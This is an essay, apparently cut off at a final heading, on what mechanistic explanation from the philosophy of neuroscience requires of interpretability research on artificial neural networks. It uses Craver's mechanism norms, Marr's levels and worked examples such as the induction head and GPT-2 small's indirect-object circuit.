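# The limits of mechanistic explanation for artificial neural networks: arguments from the philosophy of neuroscience

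## What a mechanistic explanation is, in brains and in artificial networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic units. It gets its abilities from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a trained network does by its internal causal structure, meaning which parts it has, what they do and how they work together. Neuroscientists have long explained brains in much the same way, and philosophers of neuroscience have argued for decades about what such explanations require and where they fail. Those arguments are now relevant to artificial networks, which researchers can inspect far more completely than any brain.

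Each unit in a network receives numbers from other units, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the total. A unit with inputs 1, 0 and 2 and weights 0.5, −3 and 0.25 gets a total of 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1. A common rule leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so this unit passes on 1. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers the units produce, called activations, change with every input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* describes biological neurons with the same idealised scheme, in which firing rates are the inputs and the strengths of synapses are the weights.

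Anyone with a copy of a network can read and alter any of these numbers, and run the program again under identical conditions. But reading the numbers doesn't reveal why a language model continues a sentence with one word rather than another. Running the model on a new sentence shows what it does there, which is one more piece of behaviour to explain. The philosophical literature on mechanisms offers a fairly precise account of what might be missing.

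### Parts, activities and organisation

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from set-up to finishing conditions. Entities are the things in the mechanism, and activities are what those things do, usually described with verbs such as "bind", "repel", "rotate" and "open". The definition needs both because things produce change only through what they do, as when penicillin clears up pneumonia. Organisation covers where the entities are, how they are oriented, and the order, rate and duration of their activities.

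Later philosophers loosened this definition. The "minimal" definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) requires only parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for a phenomenon. It does not require regularity, so a process that runs once can count. It also does not require a purpose, whereas *Explanation* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen 2005) had defined a mechanism as a structure performing a function. The same entry allows mechanisms to have feedback, chance steps and components spread across the whole system. Allowing distributed components matters for artificial networks, where the parts responsible for a behaviour are seldom in one place.

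Every mechanism is the mechanism of some phenomenon, and the phenomenon determines which parts belong to the mechanism. A language model therefore has no single mechanism. A model that translates, does arithmetic and refuses certain requests has a mechanism for each, and the three mechanisms may share many parts.

The standard example of mechanistic explanation comes from the action potential, the brief electrical pulse a nerve cell uses to signal. The phenomenon to be explained is how the cell's voltage changes. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During a pulse, the voltage rises to roughly +50 millivolts, falls below its resting value and then recovers, all within a few milliseconds.

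The parts are the cell membrane, the sodium and potassium ions on either side of it, and the channels, which are proteins that span the membrane and let particular ions through. Machamer and colleagues describe the activities of the sodium channel step by step. As the pulse spreads along the nerve fibre, the change in voltage repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped stretch of the channel. The corkscrew rotates and opens a pore. Hairpin-shaped stretches of the protein then move into the pore, and their charges make it selective for sodium. Sodium flows in because there is more of it outside and the negative interior attracts it, and this raises the voltage further. Potassium channels open a little later, potassium flows out, and the voltage falls again. These channels are also slow to close, so the voltage drops below its resting value.

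The pulse depends heavily on how the parts and their activities are organised. Sodium has to be more concentrated outside the cell than inside, and the potassium channels have to open later than the sodium channels. If both kinds opened together, the outflow of potassium would largely cancel the inflow of sodium, and the same parts engaged in the same activities would produce little or no pulse.

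### What separates an explanation from a good model

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential in 1952, long before anyone knew the structure of an ion channel. The equations reproduce the pulse very accurately, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that the equations did not explain it. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, agrees. He calls the equations a phenomenal model, one that gets from inputs to outputs correctly without describing what happens in between, as Ptolemy's epicycles did for the planets.

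Craver concedes that scientists' opinions cannot settle what *ought* to count as an explanation, and his own argument is practical. A phenomenal model summarises how a system behaves under conditions already observed. Someone who knows the mechanism can also see why those relations hold, and therefore when they will change or fail. That person can answer more questions about what would happen if things were different, and has more control over the system.

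Craver places models on a scale, with sketches at one end. A sketch names some parts and activities but leaves gaps, which are harmful only when a filler term hides them. His list of such terms includes "encode", "process" and "represent", which are all common in interpretability research. The claim that a unit "encodes sentiment" is a placeholder until someone shows how the unit comes to respond that way and what later units do with its activation.

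An ideally complete description, at the other end of the scale, includes every entity, activity and feature of organisation that is relevant to any aspect of the phenomenon. Craver does not recommend writing one, because it would be unwieldy for prediction and, in his words, "utterly unilluminating to human beings", who cannot keep track of so many interactions at once. How much detail an explanation should have depends on who is asking and why, but Craver holds that whether a detail is relevant to the phenomenon is a fact about the world.

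A mechanistic model can be complete and still be false. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that *could* produce the phenomenon, while a how-actually model describes the ones that do. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but people do not multiply that way in their heads. Machamer and colleagues give the example of the physicist George Gamow, who proposed in 1954 that the double helix of DNA has holes of different shapes, into which amino acids fit in the right order to make a protein. James Watson proposed that the holes were in RNA instead. The proposal had suitable parts, a suitable activity and some evidence behind it. It failed when biologists found that the RNA of ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA is, has much the same sequence across species whose DNA differs greatly. RNA that similar could hardly have holes of enough different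 shapes to order so many different proteins.

Machamer and colleagues conclude from cases like this that an explanation can be intelligible without being correct. The story of the holes makes protein synthesis intelligible, but it is false. A tidy account of a network deserves suspicion for the same reason.

### Levels, and the test for being a part

Mechanisms nest inside one another. The opening of a sodium channel is a component of the mechanism that changes a cell's voltage, and that change is a component of the mechanism that passes signals between cells. On Craver's account, one item is at a lower level than another only if it is a working part of the other. Levels are therefore local to a particular mechanism, and size does not define them.

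Machamer and colleagues say that a mechanistic description "bottoms out" in entities and activities that a field takes as unproblematic, which for neurobiologists usually means molecules and ions. In an artificial network, the lowest level is arithmetic that is already understood, with every unit multiplying, adding and applying its activation function. Sodium and potassium channels differ in kind, and this difference helps to explain the nerve impulse, but two units in the same layer of a network often differ only in their weights and connections. Researchers who want parts that do recognisably different things therefore have to look for them at some level above the arithmetic.

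They also need a way to tell a working part from something that is merely inside the system. Craver proposed mutual manipulability, which holds that three conditions are together sufficient for something to be a component: it lies within the system, changing it changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes it. Sodium channels meet these conditions. The pulse fails when the pufferfish poison tetrodotoxin blocks them, and they open when an experimenter sets off a pulse.

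The proposal gives only a sufficient condition, so a real component can fail it. The third clause is a bigger problem because a whole is made of its parts. An experimenter who makes the cell fire has already altered the channels, so the experiment cannot show one thing acting on a separate thing. Many philosophers now treat mutual manipulability as evidence that something is a component and look for a different account of what makes it one. Craver, with Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich, has since proposed that components are whatever lies causally between a mechanism's input and its output. This newer proposal suits artificial networks well because every path from input to output can be traced.

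### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned these norms into the "model-to-mechanism mapping" (3M) requirement for mathematical models. Under 3M, a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among those components.

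Hodgkin and Huxley's equation for the sodium current shows where the line falls:

$$I_{Na} = \bar{g}_{Na}\, m^3 h\, (V - E_{Na})$$

Here $V$ is the voltage across the membrane, $E_{Na}$ is the voltage at which sodium would stop flowing, and $\bar{g}_{Na}$ is the maximum sodium conductance, where conductance is how easily sodium can cross the membrane. All three are physical quantities. The variables $m$ and $h$ range from 0 to 1 and describe how the conductance changes over time. In 1952 nobody knew what $m$ corresponded to in the membrane, and Hodgkin and Huxley raised it to the third power because that fitted their curves. Physiologists could map this part of the equation onto the membrane only after they had worked out how its channels open and close.

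Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?*, argues that the equations are explanatory without the molecular detail, which they leave out on purpose, and that they explain the behaviour of the whole cell as the product of many small events within it. Ross objects to the view, attributed to Kaplan and Craver, that a model explains more as it includes more mechanistic detail. The *Mechanisms in Science* entry, which Craver co-wrote, calls this a misreading and says that a model must contain *some* information about the mechanism, which abstract or idealised models can do. The original paper gives Ross's reading some support, since Kaplan and Craver write that models have explanatory force "to the extent, and only to the extent" that they reveal causal structure. But adding detail to a model does not always reveal more of the relevant causal structure, and the weaker reading is also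 more defensible.

Applied to artificial networks, the requirement rules some things out at once. The finding that a model's error falls smoothly as its training data grow is useful for forecasting, and it corresponds to no component of any network. A proposed algorithm for how a network does sums is a better candidate, provided that the intermediate quantities in the algorithm match something in the activations. (Causal abstraction, a formal theory of when interventions on a network match interventions on a simpler algorithm, tries to make that proviso exact.)

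### Is the explanation in the world or on the page?

The word "explanation" has two uses that are easily confused. On the ontic view, the explanation of the action potential is the mechanism in the nerve itself, whether or not anybody has described it. On the epistemic view, an explanation is a representation, such as a diagram, a text or a model, that someone can use to understand the phenomenon. Craver usually uses the word in the ontic sense and Bechtel in the epistemic sense. The two views are closer than their names suggest, since no defender of the ontic view denies that scientists need representations to convey what they have found.

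The distinction between the epistemic and ontic views makes the puzzle about readable weights less strange. On the epistemic view there is no puzzle, because a file of numbers that no one can use to understand the network's behaviour does not yet explain it. On the ontic view the explanation is already present in the network, but researchers have yet to identify it. Even then, the file is not the explanation, because a mechanism contains only what is relevant to the phenomenon being explained, while the file contains every weight and does not mark the relevant ones.

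### Marr's levels

Neuroscientists and computer scientists often mean something else by "levels". David Marr, who studied vision in the 1970s, held that one has to ask three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what representation and algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the algorithm. He called these the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels. His example was a cash register. It computes addition because the rules of addition are the right ones for combining prices into a bill. The algorithm might add decimal digits from right to left and carry the ones. The implementation might be toothed wheels or transistors.

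Levels of mechanism relate a whole to its working parts, as a nerve pulse relates to an ion channel, whereas Marr's levels are three descriptions of the same thing. Carrying ones is not a component of addition in the way that a wheel is a component of a cash register. One can therefore ask all three of Marr's questions about the whole register and again about a single wheel inside it. Some critics of mechanistic interpretability argue that it addresses Marr's questions about algorithm and implementation but neglects his question about what is computed and why.

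### The vocabulary of network research

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, such as a curved edge in an image or the use of French in a text. The simplest arrangement would be one unit for each feature, but researchers often find polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things.

The leading explanation for this is superposition. A network may encode more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across many units, and letting the directions overlap. For example, two units can hold three features if the directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each 120 degrees from the others. When only the second feature is present, a reading along the first direction gives −0.5, and the rule that replaces negative totals with zero removes this interference. When the second and third are present together,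 each reads at half its proper strength. The scheme therefore works as long as few features occur at once. The first unit's activation changes with all three features and doesn't represent any one of them, so units may be the wrong parts to use in a mechanistic explanation, even though they look like the obvious ones. One popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

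A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a particular task. The best-known example is found in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers contain attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Given the sequence A B A B A, a transformer tends to continue with B. A head in an earlier layer records at each position which symbol came just before it. A head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses this record to locate a position that follows an earlier A, since A is the current symbol. That position contains B, so the head makes B more likely as the next symbol. This explanation includes a phenomenon (continuing the pattern), parts (the two heads), their activities, and their organisation (one head must come before the other).

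Researchers test such claims by intervention. In ablation, they remove a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and see whether the behaviour gets worse. Patching is more selective. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and replaces one component's activation with the stored value. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information that affects the answer. Both procedures correspond to the second clause of mutual manipulability, since they change the part to see whether the whole changes.

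### How "mechanistic" came to interpretability

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), it first appeared in public in the Circuits thread, a series of articles on image-recognition networks that began in March 2020. In the opening article, Olah and colleagues aimed to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". Much of the thread's vocabulary, including "neurons" and "circuits", came from neuroscience, as did its method. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex to find out which stimuli made them fire. Olah and colleagues did the same with artificial units, then used the weights to determine how the units in one layer build their responses from those in the previous layer, a step that had no counterpart in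 Hubel and Wiesel's work.

Olah has said that he chose the word "mechanistic" in "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the work from saliency methods, which were then losing credibility. Those methods highlight the pixels in an image that most affect a network's answer.

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four later uses of "mechanistic". The narrow technical sense covers research that finds causal mechanisms, at the level of a network's intermediate representations, for all or part of how the network turns input into output. The broad technical sense covers any study of a network's internals. The other two senses are cultural. One refers to the work of a particular community, which formed around concerns about AI safety and published mostly on blogs and forums, and the other refers to interpretability research in general. The cultural uses lead to inconsistencies. For example, one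 popular guide to the field classed activation patching as mechanistic but classed the paper it credited with the technique as not mechanistic.

A few researchers want a stricter standard than any of these, requiring a mechanistic explanation to give a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the usual account of the induction head would not meet this standard, because it does not explain how the model recognises that the text is repeating or how it gets from attending to B to predicting it. These gaps make the account a sketch in Craver's terms.

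Even the narrow technical sense differs slightly from the philosophers' sense. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to causal modelling, where a mechanism is a function that maps some variables to others under "lawlike regularities". Machamer and colleagues held that regularities explain nothing by themselves, and that the activities sustaining them explain the phenomenon. The two ideas overlap a good deal in practice, since both call for interventions on the parts. The broad technical sense differs much more. It includes studies that report only which inputs correlate with high activation in a unit, and such a correlation is not a mechanism on any of the definitions above.

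## The view that finding the mechanism explains the network

On the most optimistic view of interpretability, researchers have explained a network's behaviour once they have found the parts responsible for it, what each part does and how the parts work together. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives one reason to find this view attractive. People who argue about what a language model can do often describe it as predicting the next word or multiplying matrices. Both descriptions fit a model that can do arithmetic and a model that can't, so neither explains the difference. Millière and Buckner call arguing from such descriptions the Re-description Fallacy. An account of the mechanism could explain the difference, and researchers could also use it to change what the model does.

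### Why piecemeal explanations fall short

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, defend the position by pointing to what other methods miss. Most research in explainable AI (XAI) follows what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many separate methods and match each one to a situation where somebody needs an explanation. LIME, for example, approximates a classifier's decision with a simple linear model to show which input features counted most. Counterfactual methods find input changes that would have led to a different decision, which could help a rejected loan applicant.

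Kästner and Crook accept that these methods work for their intended purposes, but they object that none shows how a network's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, so the methods aren't much help in predicting what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs. Using more of them doesn't solve the problem if nobody connects the results. They compare the methods to electroencephalography, which measures electrical potentials but cannot reveal the brain's structure.

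Their main example is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. A method that highlights the label shows that it mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it and ignored the fruit. Researchers who studied the model's internals found units that respond both to images of a thing and to text about it, and anyone who knows about those units would expect the mistake.

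The apple example is good evidence for looking inside networks, but weaker evidence for Kästner and Crook's larger goal, a "holistic" explanation that captures the whole functional structure of a trained model. A few units were enough to explain CLIP's error, without any account of how the rest of the model worked.

### Decomposition, localisation and recomposition

Kästner and Crook recommend using the discovery strategies of the life sciences to turn scattered findings into an account of how a system works. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) draws on Bechtel and other philosophers of biology to set these strategies out as steps. In decomposition, researchers break the behaviour into simpler operations and the system into candidate parts. In localisation, they assign each operation to a part and show that the part performs it. They can then attempt recomposition,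 building a working model from the identified parts. Researchers usually go back and forth between these steps, because a failed localisation often shows that they divided the behaviour wrongly.

Both papers use the example of the curve detectors that Olah and his colleagues studied in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. For each unit in the first five layers, the researchers generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They sorted the units into families according to what these images showed, such as lines, colour contrasts or curves. They then followed the weights backwards from the curve detectors to the input. Units that respond to simple edges feed units that respond to lines and rough curves, which in turn feed the curve detectors.

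One rival hypothesis was that the units detected a handful of particular curved objects. The researchers tested this with artificial curves and found that the units kept responding when the fill and colour changed. One of them then set the weights of a blank network by hand so that it followed the same procedure, and this network responded to test images much as the original did. The original circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe what it does.

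Kästner and Crook regard the hand-built network as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed. By itself, the network shows only that the procedure is enough to detect curves, which makes it a how-possibly model. It is much stronger evidence when combined with the traced weights, because the researchers copied the structure they had found in InceptionV1.

Some mechanists would object that a neural network is a mathematical object, not a mechanism, and that a complete mechanistic explanation would have to describe the chips that run it. Rabiza replies that computing systems are functional mechanisms, whose parts have roles that many kinds of hardware could fill. He concedes that descriptions of such systems are mechanism sketches, since they leave out physical details. For most purposes this omission is harmless. Replacing one chip with another seldom affects whether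 a model detects curves, although hardware can matter when someone wants to know why a model runs too slowly on a phone.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

The best-known worked example in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary" as the next word. Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence.

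Wang and colleagues measured the model's preference using its logits, the raw scores it assigns to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. A gap that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other. The correct name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences, and its average probability was 49%.

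A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and give the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads implement this procedure, and they sort these heads into seven classes.

The important steps begin at the second "John", where *duplicate token heads* are active. They attend to the first "John", meaning that they draw information from that position, and record that the name has occurred before. Two other kinds of head together produce the same result. *Previous token heads* copy information about the first "John" to the word after it, "went". *Induction heads*, active at the second "John", find that information and use it to register the repetition. Induction heads also continue the pattern A B A B A, but here they have a different use.

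The next steps take place at the final word, "to", where the model produces its answer. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) collect the signal that "John" is a repeat and use it to reduce the attention that the *name mover heads* give to either "John". The name mover heads copy the earlier names they attend to into the output. With less attention on "John", they attend mostly to "Mary", which raises the logit for "Mary".

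The last two classes fit the procedure less neatly. *Negative name mover heads* lower the score of the name they attend to, which works against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident and so reduce the training penalty for wrong answers. *Backup name mover heads* normally contribute little, but they start copying the correct name if someone removes the regular name movers.

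### How Wang and colleagues tested the circuit

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced what one head sent along one route, leaving its other routes unchanged. The replacement came from a sentence with the same structure and three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". If the gap between "Mary" and "John" shrank, the head had been supplying useful information along that route.

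Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the output. Replacing the contributions of three of them reduced the gap sharply, and Wang and colleagues called these three the name movers. Further experiments showed that the more strongly these heads attended to a name, the more they raised its score (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head's weights would do to a name if the head attended to nothing else. For all three name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then found the S-inhibition heads by replacing contributions one step further back.

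These experiments support claims about individual heads. To assess the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. Let $F(M)$ be the average gap between the two names in the whole model $M$, and let $F(C)$ be the gap when only the circuit $C$ is working normally. To measure $F(C)$, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They used averages rather than zeros because later parts of a model may depend on receiving a typical value.

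*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to do the task as well as the whole model, so $F(C)$ should be close to $F(M)$. *Completeness* requires the circuit to contain every part that the model uses for the task. A circuit can be faithful without being complete. Suppose someone leaves out the backup heads. The circuit still works, because the regular name movers do the copying. But if the regular name movers are then missing from both the circuit and the model, the model largely recovers and the circuit does not. For a complete circuit, removing any set of heads $K$ should have much the same effect in both cases:

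$$F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K)$$

*Minimality* requires the circuit to contain no irrelevant parts. Backup heads complicate this test too, since they look irrelevant until the regular name movers are removed.

The circuit did much better on these criteria than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the most demanding tests. It also covers only attention heads. Each layer of the model also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position separately. The model still performed well when Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first. The later MLPs must therefore contribute something that the circuit doesn't explain.

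Later work shows how narrow the explained behaviour is. *Interpretability in the Wild* was, as far as its authors knew, the largest attempt of its kind in 2022, and its task has since become a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task is roughly 80%, and 79.7% in its own run. This need not conflict with the earlier 99.3%, which counts only how often the correct name scores higher than the other one. But the model does fail on some of these prompts, and a circuit identified from average behaviour doesn't necessarily explain those failures.

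The circuit is now so well known that it is also less useful for testing AI systems that do interpretability research, because a system that appears to rediscover it may be repeating published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and credits it to Anthropic, although Wang and his colleagues were at Redwood Research.

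### How much detail an explanation needs

Critics such as Ross take Kaplan and Craver to believe that every added detail improves an explanation. If that were true, the best explanation of why GPT-2 small produced "Mary" would be a record of every calculation it performed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that such a record is always available and amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. They don't consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

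Craver and Kaplan have replied that only *relevant* details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the contrast being explained. For example, the question of why the model produced "Mary" rather than "John" has a different answer from the question of why it produced a name rather than another kind of word.

Wang and colleagues built the first of these contrasts into their experiments. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the two names, and their replacement sentences removed information about which name was correct while preserving the information that a name should come next. Whatever makes the model expect a name is irrelevant to this contrast, so omitting it doesn't make the circuit incomplete. The negative name movers are relevant because they change the gap. The later MLPs probably are too, so the explanation is incomplete without them.

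This reply deals with irrelevant detail but doesn't settle how deep an explanation should go. A head that is relevant to the contrast has parts, down to individual weights, and many of these are relevant too. If more relevant detail is always better, researchers seem to have a reason to keep adding it until they reach the arithmetic.

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, offer a way to decide when a model has enough detail. They ask whether artificial networks can explain the brain, but their point also applies to explanations of the networks themselves. Neuroscientists already leave things out when they choose what to measure. Someone who averages a cell's firing over time assumes that finer timing doesn't matter for the behaviour in question. Cao and Yamins argue that a mechanistic model may be this abstract as long as it is "runnable", meaning that it keeps enough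 of the causal structure to reproduce the phenomenon. Their 3M++ requirement adds this condition to the 3M requirement, along with a rule that researchers should map a model onto a brain the same way they map one animal's brain onto another's.

The name circuit is runnable, since it still does most of the task when the other heads supply only average values. The full network is runnable too, so the condition sets a minimum level of detail but no maximum. Cao and Yamins limit the detail with a separate requirement that an explanatory model be intelligible, meaning that people can reason with it. Saphra and Wiegreffe similarly say that complete causal explanations would be burdensome, and that researchers rely on simplified causal models that remain faithful to the original. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a rough account may be enough for steering a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical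 system would need a far more precise one.

### Matching the steps as well as the answers

A runnable model can still reproduce a network's behaviour through different steps from the network's own. One program might add numbers by carrying digits and another by looking up the answers in a stored table. Their outputs could be identical, but an explanation of how one works would be false of the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from *explanatory* faithfulness, where it also follows the same steps. For an explanation that predicts activations $s_i$ at each layer $i$, explanatory faithfulness is how closely these match the network's real activations $x_i$ over a specified range of inputs.

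They class Wang and colleagues' criterion of faithfulness as behavioural because it compares outputs. That is fair to the criterion, but the study also included experiments on copying and attention, which tested whether particular heads performed the steps in the proposed procedure. These experiments are evidence of explanatory faithfulness, although they do not establish a match at every layer.

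Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give four conditions that an explanation has to meet to count as mechanistic interpretability:

- It must be *model-level*, which means that it explains the network itself. A product built on a language model may also include search tools, a procedure for choosing among outputs, or several models working together. Explaining the network may not be enough to explain how such a product behaves.
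- It must be *ontic*, which here means that the parts it mentions are real. A story in which the aether pushes a bottle and the bottle knocks a pen off a desk describes a sequence of causes, but it fails this condition because there is no aether.
- It must be *causal-mechanistic*, tracing a continuous chain from cause to effect. Saying that a metal rod expands because all metals expand when heated cites a law. Saying that its atoms vibrate more and move further apart describes a mechanism.
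- It must be *falsifiable*, so that some possible result would count against it. The claim that name movers copy names meets this condition, because a low copying score would have counted heavily against it.

Taken literally, the demand for an unbroken causal chain would exclude both the name circuit, which leaves out the MLPs, and the usual account of the induction head. The conditions make more sense as a goal than as a strict requirement. They don't rank the explanations that satisfy them, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the virtues of a good explanation to a companion paper.

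Explanatory faithfulness assumes that a network contains a definite procedure for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this assumption with a version of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true. Networks succeed on data they weren't trained on, so they have probably learned real structure in the world and use it in their calculations. If a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, including after interventions, it probably describes those calculations.

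Ptolemy's epicycles predicted the positions of the planets well but described no real mechanism, so predictive success is weak evidence that an explanation has found one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a stronger argument because they require correct predictions at every intermediate step and under intervention. Even so, an explanation that meets this standard doesn't rule out a different one that meets it equally well.

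### Why networks may be easier to explain than brains

Kästner and Crook consider an objection to borrowing the methods of neuroscience, which is that neuroscientists still have no comprehensive mechanistic account of the brain. They reply that artificial networks are much better suited to these methods. A network's developers know its architecture, training procedure and all its weights. They can record every activation, whereas a neuroscientist can record only a small fraction of a human brain's cells at once.

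Experiments on networks are also exactly repeatable. Wang and colleagues could run GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences without the model changing between them. An animal's brain is never in exactly the same state twice, so neuroscientists have to average over many trials and assume that the differences between trials don't matter.

The greatest advantage of studying artificial networks rather than brains is in intervention. Neuroscientists can control chosen cells with light, but they first have to alter the cells genetically. Path patching is far more precise, because it changes what one attention head sends to one destination while every other destination receives the original signal. It is hard to imagine doing this with a neuron in a living brain. Neuroscientists also can't redesign a brain to make it easier to study, but Kästner and Crook point out that developers can do this with networks,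 for example by using simpler, linear operations wherever this reduces performance only slightly.

This access makes evidence easy to gather, but researchers still have to interpret it. They can set an activation to any value, but they must decide which value counts as removing a component, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they used zero. The backup heads also complicate interpretation, because removing one part changed what other parts did.

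### The assumption that people can understand what they find

Full access would be of little use if networks relied on concepts that people can't grasp. With effort and a good explanation, people may be able to learn some of the concepts that a machine uses and humans don't yet understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that no explanation could make intelligible to a human.

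Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts matter little or not at all. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, and the weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Neither form is precise yet, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave defining the class of systems and working out how to measure "most" to future work.

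Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak form to be true. If it is false, researchers might still isolate a circuit and show that it reproduces a behaviour, but they could not say what its parts were doing in terms anyone understood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that researchers would then have reason to change direction, especially those who hope interpretability will make AI safer. Other approaches might remain useful, such as reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But as machines made more discoveries, people would increasingly depend on knowledge that no human had.

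Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for the principle. Kästner and Crook, answering a similar worry, point out that scientists regularly invent concepts for unfamiliar things. For instance, the researchers who studied InceptionV1 borrowed the term "motif" from systems biology for a pattern of connections that recurs across a network. This is a good reason not to give up early, but it doesn't show that human understanding has no limits.

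The successful circuits are weaker evidence for the principle than they may seem. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", so they already knew of an understandable procedure that would solve it. Their results show that a network can implement such a procedure, but give little indication of how often networks do so on tasks where nobody can write one down.

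## The view that a mechanism explains only together with an account of task and behaviour

On a second view of interpretability, finding the parts of any network explains its behaviour only alongside an account of what task the network is performing and how it behaves across the situations it meets. For example, without a known procedure to look for, Wang and colleagues might have found 26 attention heads that affected the answer but had little idea what the heads were doing. The argument for this view began with research on vision.

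### Feathers and flight

In the 1950s and 1960s, neuroscientists learned a great deal by recording from single cells. Horace Barlow found cells in the frog's retina that respond most strongly to something like a small black disc moving back and forth. Frogs that see such a disc turn towards it, jump and snap, so the cells looked like "bug detectors". By 1972 Barlow had concluded that a description of how each nerve cell responds to other cells and influences them would be enough to understand what the nervous system does.

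In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, Marr (1982) recalls his 1969 proposal that the cerebellum is a large memory for motor skills, in which each of 15 million cells can learn more than 200 patterns. He still thought this might be right, but he was disappointed that it didn't explain how to program a mechanical arm. It suggested that a versatile arm would need a large, simple memory at some point, but not why, or what the memory should contain.

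Marr applied the same test to the visual system. Suppose someone finds a "grandmother cell", which fires only when a person's grandmother comes into view. The discovery would show that the cell exists, but not why the brain has one or how the brain builds it from the outputs of earlier cells. Researchers who knew the answers could write a program that did the same job. Neuroscientists had found cells that respond to hands, but this didn't enable anyone to program a hand detector. People discovered that even finding edges is hard only when they tried to program computers to see. Important edges often produce no clear change in brightness, and textured surfaces produce many changes that aren't edges.

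The best-known version of the argument compares perception with flight. Marr returns to the comparison near the end of *Vision* (1982), writing that nobody can understand perception by thinking only about neurons, "just as flight cannot be understood by studying only feathers". Aerodynamics provides the context in which feathers make sense. He adds that it is no use trying to understand the fast Fourier transform, a procedure for breaking a signal into frequencies, in terms of the transistors of the computer that runs it.

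Interpretability researchers have sometimes passed Marr's programming test, as they did when they built a curve detector by hand. Marr would also have asked why a network that classifies photographs should detect curves at all, which the circuit alone doesn't explain.

### Controlling a behaviour without understanding it

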